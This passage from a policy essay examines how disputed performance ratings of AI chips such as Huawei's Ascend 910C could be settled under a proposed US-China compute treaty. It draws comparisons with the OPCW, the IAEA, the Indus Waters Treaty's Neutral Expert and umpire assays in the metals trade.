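The staff would then run a test they had published before anyone submitted a chip, using the same workloads on the samples and on an H100. Engineers from both governments could watch and supply faster software if they had any. A second laboratory should repeat the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away for testing.

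Next, the owner and the challenger would receive a draft report with the raw timings and have a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, to object. The owner might complain that the testers had cooled the chips better than any data centre would, or the challenger that the software had left some cores idle. The staff would answer each objection in writing, repeat tests where necessary, and issue a figure with its margin of error. All this would probably take two or three months.

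The procedure suits a dispute about how fast a chip runs. But if staff decided on their own authority whether memory should count towards a rating, they would be making policy, and the losing government would object on those grounds.

### Reporting a fact and changing an obligation

Suppose China has filled a cap of one million H100-equivalents with 910Cs rated at 0.61, and the staff then find that the rating should be 0.77. If the staff can only report facts, the two governments learn that the old rating was wrong and start arguing about what to do. If the treaty makes the staff's figure the official rating, China goes 26% over its cap on the day the figure is published, even though it has added no chips.

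The International Data Centre of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation in Vienna collects signals from seismometers and other sensors around the world and publishes the time, place and magnitude of each event. The treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements" about the nature of an event to the member states, so the staff never announce that a country has tested a bomb. After North Korea's test of September 2017, the data centre put the magnitude at 6.1. Japan used that figure to raise its estimate of the yield to 160 kilotons, while South Korea had estimated 50 kilotons from its own lower magnitude. The gap had no legal importance, because a ban on all nuclear explosions applies whatever the yield, whereas under a compute cap the states would be disputing the number itself.

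The data centre's modest role may help explain why it has kept operating for more than two decades even though the treaty has never entered into force. The treaty is not in force partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and report whether each state has accounted for its nuclear material. A Board of Governors with 35 member states then decides, by majority vote if necessary, whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In November 2003 the staff reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for many years. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Hardly anyone disputed the main facts in the meantime, but the Board held back the legal finding while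 European governments negotiated with Iran.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, also separates the two jobs. Its Technical Secretariat carries out inspections and must inform the Executive Council of any doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. The 41-member Council then decides what to do. It has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, but it can also act with the votes of two-thirds of its members. If two states disagree about what the convention means, they must negotiate under Article XIV (reproduced by the legal website Lewik), and they can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The article gives the secretariat no power to settle such disputes.

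| Body | What the staff report | Who judges compliance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban data centre | Time, place and magnitude of events | Each state for itself | None |
| IAEA | Whether a state has accounted for its nuclear material | Board of 35 states | Majority |
| OPCW | Inspection results and, since 2018, who used chemical weapons in Syria | Executive Council of 41 states, or all members in conference | Two-thirds |
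| MIRI draft | Monitoring results and proposed definitions | United States and China | Both |

Whether the secretariat only reports on a chip or also decides its rating depends on how precisely the treaty defines the rating. If a fixed formula ties the rating to peak speed, the staff who establish the speed also establish the rating, and would in effect be changing what a state may own despite having no formal power. A vaguer definition would keep that power with the governments but leave them more to argue about.

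### The 2018 vote on chemical weapons

States may block an investigation when it asks technical staff a more political question, as happened with the OPCW in Syria. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations identified those responsible for chemical attacks there until its mandate ran out in 2017. Russian vetoes in the Security Council then blocked several attempts to restart such investigations, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. OPCW staff could still establish that someone had used sarin or chlorine in a particular town, but they could not identify the attacker.

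Eleven governments called a special conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members in June 2018. By 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, the members told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Abstentions do not count under the two-thirds rule, so the proposal had 77% of the votes. The United States voted for it, and China, Russia and India voted against. McLeish records the arguments in *Chemical weapons*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. Russia held that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that naming a culprit was part of that power. Iran said the convention had never given the secretariat the right to name one. Supporters thought the existing text already did.

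Formally, the staff remained fact-finders. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, instructed them to report "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons and left questions of non-compliance to the Executive Council. But once the staff named the Syrian air force as the attacker, the Council had little left to decide, because the convention forbids any use of chemical weapons. A chip secretariat applying a precise formula would likewise leave little to decide.

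The opponents then contested the budget. In October 2018, a budget that included money for the new work won the Executive Council's vote by 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, but fell one vote short of the required two-thirds of the Council's 41 members. The full conference passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27. China and Russia proposed a working group to review how the staff carried out the June decision, but lost by 82 votes to 30. The five-yearly review conference that followed could not agree on a final report. According to SIPRI, differences over Syria proved insurmountable at the next one in 2023 as well.

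The staff continued their work anyway. Their first report found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017, and the Executive Council responded with a decision against Syria, HSToday reported. A second report, in April 2021, blamed Syria for an attack at Saraqib, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*. The conference then voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's membership rights. FDD (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, concluded that Russia had delayed the organisation's decisions without halting its work, and the votes support that conclusion.

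The dispute did lasting damage to the staff's standing with the losing side. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the secretariat until July 2018, later wrote on EA WorldView that the divisions over Syria had worsened since he left. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in 2024, Russia's UN ambassador still accused the secretariat of "violations and falsifications" (Nebenzia, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*). He claimed that the final report on an attack at Douma had been heavily edited, and that former inspectors had confirmed this. A chip secretariat would also edit drafts into final reports, so it would be wise to give both governments every draft and all the raw data.

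The staff had never been able to confirm that Assad's declaration of his chemical weapons was complete, and events have since vindicated them. In 2026, with help from Syria's new government, inspectors found an undeclared cache that included rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to the United Nations. Yet when Syria began destroying the material, Russia and China both praised its progress, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. Russia's opinion of the staff seems to depend more on how much a finding harms its interests than on the quality of the chemistry.

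The same organisation had less trouble deciding which chemicals to control, a question much closer to rating a chip. The convention's schedules list the chemicals subject to the strictest controls. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury attack. Russia responded with five proposals. The secretariat evaluated them all, and in November 2019 the members agreed by consensus on a version of each side's list. The changes took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal, which would be a long delay in the chip market. Still, governments managed to agree on which chemicals to list while disagreeing about who had used chemical weapons. For chips, that suggests keeping a product's rating well separate from any accusation against the state that owns it.

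All these decisions were made by vote, so the majority could fund the staff over Russia's objections and keep Russia off the Executive Council. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). In a compute treaty led by the United States and China, a majority could not overrule either country unless both had agreed to majority voting beforehand.

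### The institutions in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets up an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and other tasks. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead the technical body for four years and may reappoint that person once. The Council acts only by consensus, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

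The draft sets no national compute cap, so a chip's rating matters mainly because any connected or co-located group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be housed in a declared facility and monitored. Under the November text, a group crosses this threshold if it exceeds either a speed limit or a memory limit. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s. A 910C has 128 gigabytes, so eleven of them exceed the limit whatever their speed. Rahman's count of 26 such chips under the allowance was based on speed alone. The dispute over 0.61 and 0.77 would therefore have no effect at this threshold. Negotiators could copy this approach, since memory capacity is much easier to check than speed, but it would not help with a national cap, where every chip adds to the total.

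The definition of a rating is fairly careful. It excludes the higher of Nvidia's two advertised speeds for the H100, and equivalent figures for other chips. But it allows a rating to be based on either 16-bit speed or TPP and doesn't specify which applies if they differ. Huawei's Atlas 350 would be rated 0.43 by its 16-bit speed and 0.39 by its 4-bit TPP. The draft doesn't describe a test procedure for new chips.

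The draft treaty leaves such details to the technical body and to annexes that have not been written yet. Someone who helped write the web version of the treaty said in an online discussion that the drafters had largely tried to leave questions like what counts as an AI chip to that body, and that their own opinions were weak. That is reasonable for a first draft, but the body's staff would have to settle some of the most contested definitions in the treaty, and their answers would be subject to a veto.

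The text is not quite consistent on how those answers take effect. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, while Article XIV says it "may change" them, subject to the Council's veto. Under the first wording, a new rating would wait for both governments to approve it, but under the second it would apply until one of them objected. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so the two wordings could differ in practice by only a day.

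If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change certain limits immediately, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. The article lists three such limits: the thresholds for the total computation used in training, the size at which a group of chips must be declared, and the boundaries of restricted research. Chip ratings and definitions are not on the list, so on a plain reading the Director-General cannot change them this way.

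The Director-General could try to work around this by changing the limit on the size of an undeclared group. Leaving the memory test aside, suppose the 910C had an official rating of 0.61 but the staff believed it should be 0.77. Cutting the limit from 16 to 12.7 H100-equivalents would reduce the number of 910Cs allowed in an undeclared group from 26 to 20, the same number that a rating of 0.77 would allow under the old limit. But it would also reduce the number of H100s allowed from 16 to 12, and the owners of every correctly rated chip would have a grievance. After thirty days, the old limit would return unless both governments wanted to keep the new one.

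### A disputed rating under Article XI

Article XI of the draft deals with disputes in general. China might rate a Chinese accelerator with 64 gigabytes of memory at 0.8 H100-equivalents, while the United States rates it at 1.0. If a Chinese company kept 18 of them in an ordinary office, their combined memory would be 1,152 gigabytes, below the limit. At China's rating the group would total 14.4 H100-equivalents and could stay undeclared, but at the American rating it would total 18 and be illegal to keep there.

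The United States would notify China and send copies to the Director-General and the Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the five-day deadline is half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because digital developments spread so fast, and that even five days may be too long. China could meet the deadline by sending a specification sheet that repeats the 0.8 figure.

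Article XI sets no deadlines from that point on. The United States could ask the Council for help, and the Council could ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Since the Council needs consensus for any active decision, China could arguably block even the Council's request to the technical body. If the staff did test the chip and recommended 1.0, China could veto the new rating. A finding that China had broken the agreement would also need China's vote, as would a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) if the United States wanted to see the office for itself.

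The same thing would happen to China if it questioned an American chip. In both cases the staff could finish their work promptly and still leave the rating unchanged.

The draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, so the American government would still at least have a test result from a staff that China helps to pay for. Less reassuringly, Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, where there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Eighteen chips with a doubtful rating would not meet that standard, but a suspicious government might think that a thousand such groups in one country did. Scher and colleagues say that they chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting,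 but a deadlocked Council would not issue one.

Article VIII of the draft would make such disputes rarer because it restricts research into the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so few new products would need a rating. But whether a new chip is "more performant" than its predecessor also depends on how it is rated, so a dispute over the rating could become a dispute over whether the maker was allowed to design the chip.

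The web version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, makes the staff's proposals much more likely to pass. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the Council cannot agree on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could change the rating of an American or a Chinese chip. That would end the deadlock, but both governments would be giving a great deal of power to countries that make no advanced chips. This version also rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second instead of 989, which would move a cap of one million chips by about a thousand.

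### Speed, consistency and memory

Supporters of a secretariat can argue that it would work faster because its laboratory, software and reference chips would be ready before a dispute began. A commission has to negotiate each joint test, and an outside expert has to be found and briefed. But the OPCW's investigators took almost ten years to name the Syrian air force as responsible for a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita. They did so in January 2026, after the first investigation in which Syria had cooperated, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). Chips are easier to study than old battlefields, but a secretariat would still need access to the evidence to work quickly.

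Consistency is a stronger argument. A treaty might need ratings for dozens of accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and others. If different people rated each one, small differences in method would build up, and every government would look for the most favourable precedent. A single staff using one test would treat Huawei's and Nvidia's chips the same way, or at least make any difference easy to spot. It could also publish a rating for every chip on the market, disputed or not, so a contested rating would look like one entry in a long table rather than a judgement against one country.

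A permanent staff also keeps records. A secretariat could store the sample chips, repeat the test a year later and see whether better software had raised the score. In Syria, OPCW inspectors kept their questions about the country's chemical weapons declaration open for more than a decade, long after a panel formed for a single dispute would have dissolved. When a cooperative government took over, the inspectors knew what to ask for. Flatoff reports that the new government has arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

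### Capture, cost and samples

Critics would worry that one of the governments could gain control of the staff. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a Director-General's second term. The two states would also supply the regular budget and have to agree on it each year. A Director-General who gave either country's chip an unwelcome rating would know that a second term and the budget both depended on that country's consent. This pressure would exist even if every engineer on the staff were impartial, which would be hard to arrange.

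Better rules could reduce the pressure. The Director-General could serve one long, non-renewable term, and last year's budget could continue automatically if the parties failed to adopt a new one. Publishing the test software and the raw timings to both governments would make a biased rating easy to expose. These protections would be easy to add and would improve the draft, but they wouldn't remove the influence of the two largest funders, who could still recall the Director-General together or quietly stop paying.

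Testing would cost far less than the $8.9 billion at stake over the 910C. At the $26,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, thirty samples of one chip type would cost $780,000, and the staff could return most of them in working order. Sampling twenty types a year would cost about $16 million. Laboratories, salaries and security would add more, perhaps several times as much.

Security could become expensive. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught members of Russia's military intelligence service preparing to break into the OPCW's computer network from a spot near its headquarters, McLeish reports. The OPCW found no sign that any information had leaked, but its members later voted for a special fund for computer systems. A secretariat with design files from Nvidia and Huawei would also be a target for spies. Under the MIRI draft, the American government could get Huawei's files, and the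 Chinese government Nvidia's, without spying, because the technical body must protect commercial secrets but must not withhold information from either country. Chipmakers would then submit as little as they could. The treaty should let the technical body withhold design files from both governments, and the staff should rely on timed tests wherever these are enough.

Getting samples is harder, because an owner can delay, choose slow chips or refuse. A secretariat could buy many accelerators on the open market without asking anyone, but not processors that a company builds only for its own data centres or that a state reserves for its armed forces. For those, the staff would need a right to take samples. The MIRI draft nearly provides one, since it places inspectors in declared data centres and has the technical body coordinate monitoring of chip production, including the testing of finished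 chips at factories. An inspector at the factory could set aside samples before the owner knew which ones would go to the laboratory. If the owner still refused, the staff could publish a rating based on the best available evidence and record the refusal next to it. The owner would then have to hand over the chips to lower a rating it thought too high.

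## Decision by an independent expert

Governments that do not want to pay for a permanent staff, or do not trust the one they have, could refer a disputed rating to a single outside specialist. In expert determination, the parties write down a technical question, agree on who will answer it and usually promise beforehand to accept the answer. Companies use this method to value shares, check the accounts of a recently sold business, or decide whether a machine meets its specification.

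Unlike an arbitrator, who decides both law and facts from the evidence and arguments the two sides present, an expert can take a sample, run a test or build a model, and can rely on professional knowledge that neither side mentioned. The expert also decides a much narrower question, such as the peak 16-bit speed of a particular chip, and rules on little or no law. The answer can be very hard to overturn. English courts, for example, generally hold the parties to an expert's answer even if it contains a mistake, provided that the expert answered the question they asked. The obvious way for a party to challenge a result is therefore to argue that someone else should have decided the question. India and Pakistan have spent about ten years arguing over who should decide a dispute between them.

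### From appointment to decision

No treaty provides for an expert on chips, so the steps here follow practice in other fields. The two governments would first choose an expert. If they had not agreed within, say, a month, an appointing authority would choose one. Finding somebody neutral is a separate difficulty. The governments would then sign terms of reference, which define what the expert may decide. For the Ascend 910C, the terms would have to identify the product by part number and specify whether "chip" means one die or both, and whether the expert should establish the design peak or time a set of workloads. They would also cover access, secrecy, fees and deadlines.

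The expert would then test sample chips, or visit the data centre that holds them, and show both governments a draft before deciding, much as a secretariat would. Unlike a secretariat, the expert owns no laboratory or reference chips and serves only for that dispute. This keeps costs down when disputes are rare, but ratings would be less consistent if there were many disputes.

### Three stages under the Indus Waters Treaty

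The fullest record of an expert deciding technical questions between two hostile states comes from the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered and signed. The treaty gives India the waters of the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers upstream of Pakistan, but only within strict design limits. Pakistan fears that a dam with too much storage would let India hold back or release water at will. The resulting disputes are partly about how to calculate a number that the treaty limits, which makes them a useful comparison for a compute cap.

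The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) reproduces the Indus Waters Treaty's rules on disputes. Every question goes first to the Permanent Indus Commission, whose two commissioners, one from each country, try to settle it by agreement. If they fail and the question falls into one of 23 listed technical categories, either commissioner can take it to a Neutral Expert, who must be "a highly qualified engineer". Other questions are legal disputes, which either government can eventually take to a Court of Arbitration, a panel formed for the case.

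The treaty also deals with a government that will not cooperate. The commissioners have two weeks to write a joint statement of their differences, after which either can send a separate one. The governments have a month to agree on an expert. If they don't, a person or body they named in advance appoints one, or failing that the World Bank does, after consulting both governments. The expert sets the procedure but must give each side an adequate hearing, and cannot deal with financial compensation unless both sides ask. The expert also decides whether a question is on the list if the commissioners disagree. On paper, this system gives neither government a veto, unlike the commissions under the US-Russian nuclear treaties.

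### The Baglihar decision of 2007

The first Neutral Expert dealt with Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. Water Power Magazine reports that formal talks in the commission began in May 2000 and later reached the heads of the two governments without producing an agreement. In January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for an expert.

Pakistan objected to three dimensions of the plant, among other things. It argued that the freeboard, the height of the dam above the highest water level, was excessive, and that the intakes, where water enters the power station, were too low. It also disputed the pondage, the volume of water that a plant may store and release to follow daily and weekly changes in electricity demand. India had calculated 37.5 million cubic metres, and Pakistan 6.22 million.

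The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer, on 10 May 2005. He met with the two governments five times, took written and oral submissions, and visited the dam site and a hydraulic model of the dam in Roorkee, India, according to the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007, 21 months after his appointment and about two years after Pakistan's request.

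| Feature | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeboard | 4.5 metres | Too high | 3 metres |
| Level of the intakes | 818 metres | Too low | 821 metres |
| Pondage (million cubic metres) | 37.5 | 6.22 | 32.56 |

The first two changes come from Rediff's report of a Pakistani minister's remarks. The pondage figure comes from *Outlets, Spillways and Power Intakes*, slides that Webb (2024) presented as counsel for Pakistan in a later case. Lafitte's pondage figure lay only 16% of the way from India's to Pakistan's, rather than at the midpoint of 21.86 million cubic metres, so he had evidently done the calculation himself.

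Both governments accepted the decision, and each could present it as a success. Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* counts six determinations, three for each side. India said the changes "all arise from calculations" and did not conflict with the treaty's basic principles, according to what appears to be an American diplomatic cable published by Dawn. The Pakistani minister stressed that India had to cut the freeboard by a third. A chip rating is a single number, so it is harder for a ruling on one chip to give both sides something they wanted. The United States and China might therefore do well to refer several disputed chips to an expert at once, some American and some Chinese.

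Lafitte had accepted that an operator could draw a reservoir below its normal minimum level to flush out sediment. In February 2013 a Court of Arbitration disagreed with this part of his reasoning. In a case about India's Kishenganga plant, it ruled that the treaty allows such flushing at new plants only in an unforeseen emergency. The ruling did not affect Baglihar, but it showed Pakistan that by going to court it could win limits on every future dam, while an expert's decision applied to only one.

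### Two forums for Kishenganga and Ratle

The current dispute concerns Kishenganga again, on a tributary of the Jhelum, and Ratle, which is under construction on the Chenab. The questions are much like those at Baglihar. India holds that a pondage of 7.55 million cubic metres at Kishenganga and 23.86 million at Ratle is within the limit, and Pakistan disagrees. The two countries also disagree about the intakes, low outlets and spillways (the openings that let floodwater past the dam) at both plants, and about Ratle's two-metre freeboard.

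Pakistan at first wanted a Neutral Expert for these questions, but on 19 August 2016 it requested a Court of Arbitration instead. India asked the World Bank for a Neutral Expert on 4 October. Pakistan's lawyers later explained that a court could "set the rules of the game" for all of India's plants on the western rivers, which is presumably also why India preferred an expert.

The World Bank feared that the two bodies would contradict each other, and on 12 December 2016 its president paused both requests. The treaty does not mention such a pause, and Pakistan considered it a breach of the bank's duties. The pause lasted almost six years. On 13 October 2022 the bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as Neutral Expert, and announced the same day that Sean Murphy, an American law professor, would chair the court.

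Each government then argued that the other's forum should not hear the case. India cited a clause that keeps any difference from going to the court "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert". Pakistan replied that its request had come first and that the real disagreement was about what the treaty meant. India appointed no arbitrators, stayed away from the court's hearings and called its orders "a nullity, liable to be ignored". The court still ruled in July 2023 that it was competent to hear the case.

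Lino heard both governments and visited the sites before ruling on his competence on 7 January 2025. He found that the design questions were on the treaty's list and stayed there even if they involved incidental questions about the treaty's meaning. He noted that the treaty does not forbid an expert and a court from working at the same time. He acknowledged that a court might be better suited to some of the incidental questions, but saw little point in waiting for a court that India would not recognise.

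His reasoning is persuasive, because almost every technical question requires some reading of the treaty, and an expert who had to stop at each one would never finish. But Pakistan's position also makes sense. Arguing about the same rule again at every new dam is expensive, and a court may reject an engineer's reading. More than eight years after the first request, nobody had decided whether any part of either plant was the right size.

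### India's withdrawal and the rulings of 2026

In April 2025 gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and declared the treaty "in abeyance". In June it asked Lino to drop his work programme, according to The Week's *India asks World Bank to pause proceedings on hydropower projects* (2025). Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension* (2025) reports that the court ruled later that month that the abeyance did not affect its power to hear the case, and that India rejected that ruling too. India then withdrew from the Neutral Expert's proceedings, which it had started.

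Lino continued his work. Pakistan filed its reply to India's submissions on 7 August 2025. A day later the court issued the ruling on general principles that Pakistan had wanted (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation*, 2025). In November Lino held a four-day meeting that only Pakistan attended.

By then Pakistan was worried about construction of the deep spillway at Ratle. Under a schedule that India had supplied in February 2025, workers would build the spillway up to its crest between December 2025 and January 2027. Pakistan's commissioner warned that undoing the work would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible". Pakistan had already asked Lino to make India promise not to build up to that level until 30 days after his second site visit. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, he refused because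 the treaty did not give him the power to do so. In November Pakistan asked him instead to decide on the spillways, intakes and freeboard by mid-June 2026, and on the pondage later.

Lino refused this as well, in a letter of 18 December published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025). He reasoned that the parts of a dam depend on one another, so if he ruled on some of them first, he might later discover that he had overlooked something, and saving a few months was not worth that risk. He also decided against a second round of written arguments or another site visit, unless India returned.

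India's absence left Lino without an answer to Pakistan's engineers, so he arranged his own check of their work. Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026), Pakistan first turns its ideas for Ratle into a design detailed enough for a computer model. Four specialists from a French engineering firm then test how sediment would build up in the reservoir and how water would flow near the intakes, and calculate how much sediment settled at Kishenganga in earlier years. They repeat Pakistan's calculations with different assumptions. Both governments receive the instructions, models and data, and can comment in writing and question the specialists at a meeting, but Lino alone makes the decision. Goriatcheva (2026), the registrar of the case, had told the parties in March that the deadline for Lino's preliminary summary no longer applied. The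 extra work probably contributed to this delay.

The court moved faster, holding a three-day hearing in April 2026 on whether the treaty was still in force and whether to restrict construction at Ratle in the meantime. India did not respond to the invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 15 May the court ruled on how to calculate maximum pondage, a question that overlaps with Lino's (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

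On 31 August the court ruled that the treaty remained binding and that India could not suspend it alone. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that the court also barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, which he expects to give in July 2027. *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement with* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a complete halt to construction, but *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports only a limit on the work. India rejected the rulings and insisted that the treaty remained suspended, according to the headline of *India rejects Hague arbitration award, insists Indus Waters Treaty remains suspended* (The Free Press Journal, 2026).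 The expert's case is still pending, according to *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (Permanent Court of Arbitration).

India's suspension, like Russia's suspension of New START, had much more to do with violent conflict than with the technical dispute. No procedure for settling ratings would prevent such a suspension. Russia stopped the New START commission by refusing to meet, but the expert and the court have continued without India. Their decisions may not change anything at Ratle, however, because India recognises neither the court nor, for now, the treaty.

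If Lino keeps to July 2027, his decision will come almost eleven years after India asked for it. A late answer still has some value for a dam, which lasts for many decades, but an accelerator would be obsolete long before then.

### Writing the question for a chip expert

The Indus treaty's list of technical questions is a good model for chips, though applying it to them is only an inference. A compute treaty could let an expert decide how many cores are active, how fast a chip runs in a specified test, how much memory it has, and whether two products contain the same hardware. The expert could then settle the dispute between 0.61 and 0.77 for the 910C, but not the one between 0.30 and 0.74 for the 910B, which is about what a rating should measure. The expert could also find out whether anyone could switch disabled cores back on, but could not decide whether such cores count.

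Parties could still fight over the forum, as India and Pakistan did, since a government that expects to lose on the engineering will say the question is legal. According to International Arbitration Attorney, a law firm's site, the Indus case shows that a treaty offering both an expert and arbitration should define their order, their priority and the effect of one decision on the other. Pratap (2026) reports in *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan* that the court eventually addressed the last point, finding that its awards and the expert's decisions are each binding within their own domains. Writing this rule into the treaty would have been far better.

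For chips, a simpler way to keep the expert working during a legal argument would be to have the expert give an answer for each reading of the treaty, for example 0.77 if "chip" means the whole package and 0.38 if it means a single die. Arbitrators could choose the reading during the expert's work or afterwards, and nobody would have to repeat the test. This works when there are only a few readings and the same measurement can be used for all of them. It would not have helped Lino much, because a change in the rules on pondage affects the design of the whole dam.

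The treaty should also require the owner to hand over sample chips when it registers the product, before any dispute starts. Lino lost access to Ratle when India withdrew, but a laboratory that already has thirty sealed chips can test them whether or not the owner takes part. Somebody must also have the power to decide which rating applies while the expert works. Lino had no such interim power over the concrete, and Pakistan had to get an order from the court almost a year and a half after India's suspension.

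### Umpire assay in the metals trade

Metal traders routinely settle measurement disputes, mostly without lawyers. A smelter pays for copper concentrate, a powder made from crushed ore, according to how much copper it contains, so the seller wants a high figure and the buyer a low one. The copper content is measured by a chemical test called an assay. If the first two assays disagree, an independent laboratory performs a third, called an umpire assay.

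While workers unload the cargo, inspectors take samples from it and seal them in identical packets. The seller and the buyer each get some, and the rest stay in reserve for the umpire. Each side has its own packet tested, and they exchange the results at the same time so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. The contract states how large a gap the two will simply share, known as the splitting limit. A typical rule for copper looks like this:

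| Result of the tests | Figure used for payment |
|---|---|
| Seller and buyer differ by no more than 0.25 percentage points | Average of the two |
| They differ by more, and the umpire's figure lies between theirs | Average of the umpire's figure and the nearer party's |
| They differ by more, and the umpire's figure lies outside theirs | The nearer party's figure |

The party whose figure was further from the umpire's pays for the third test. Contracts set different limits, and some use the umpire's figure when it lies between the other two.

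Suppose the seller finds 28.6% copper and the buyer 28.0%. The gap of 0.6 points exceeds the limit, so the umpire tests a reserve packet and finds 28.4%. The seller's result is closer, so they settle on 28.5%, the average of the umpire's and seller's results, and the buyer pays the laboratory.

Several parts of this would suit chips, especially the sealed samples and the simultaneous exchange. A splitting limit would also let the parties settle trivial gaps without an expert, but it would have to be narrow. Suppose the limit were 0.02 and the two governments rated a chip at 0.75 and 0.77. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, using the average of 0.76 would change the number of chips allowed by about 17,000 compared with either claim. At $26,000 each, those chips would be worth about $450 million, far more than any test would cost.

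The comparison fails in other ways. Someone can deliberately make a chip perform badly by running it with poor software, and copper powder has no equivalent. Traders also do business with each other month after month, so small errors in individual shipments tend to cancel out. But an error in a chip's rating applies to every chip of that type for as long as the rating stands.

### Four rules for turning a measurement into a rating

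The parties must also decide what to do with the expert's number. For example, China and the United States might open with the two published ratings of the 910C, 0.61 and 0.77 respectively, and an expert might then measure a hypothetical 0.72.

| Rule | Calculation | Rating | Chips under a cap of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measurement | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.39 million |
| Midpoint of the claims | (0.61 + 0.77) ÷ 2 | 0.69 | 1.45 million |
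| Median of all three | Middle of 0.61, 0.72 and 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.39 million |
| Closer offer | 0.72 is 0.11 from China's claim and 0.05 from the American one | 0.77 | 1.30 million |

The metals contract above would give a fifth result, 0.745, the average of 0.72 and 0.77. With the same claims and measurement, China could own about 150,000 more chips under the midpoint rule than under the closer-offer rule.

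These calculations assume that 0.72 is the best estimate of whatever the treaty counts, not just a lower limit on the chip's peak speed.

The rules also affect what governments initially claim. If the expert's measurement always becomes the rating, neither side gains by exaggerating its claim, so both will instead try to influence the choice of samples, software and test conditions.

The midpoint rule rewards exaggeration. Each time China lowers its claim by 0.10, the rating falls by 0.05. If China opened at 0.50 instead of 0.61, the midpoint would drop from 0.69 to 0.635, and the United States would have to claim 0.90 to raise it to 0.70. A government that claimed what it believed would lose to one that exaggerated. The calculation does not use the expert's measurement, so there would be little reason to hire an expert.

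Under the median rule, exaggeration is harmless, but honesty is not rewarded. The rating is the expert's measurement if that falls between the two governments' claims, and otherwise the claim nearer to it. Suppose China makes a moderate claim of 0.70, the United States claims 0.77, and the expert measures 0.68. The rating is then 0.70, which is 0.02 worse for China than the 0.68 it would have received by claiming 0.50. Both governments would therefore make extreme claims to be safe, and the median would nearly always be the expert's figure. In practice, this rule and the first one should give the same ratings, except when a government has made a concession it later regrets.

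### Final offers

The closer-offer rule comes from labour disputes. Carl Stevens (1966), in *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?*, worried that employers and unions would stop making concessions if they expected an arbitrator to split the difference. He proposed requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer unchanged. An extreme offer would then probably lose, and the fear of losing would push the two sides towards each other. Major League Baseball has used the rule for players' salaries since 1974.

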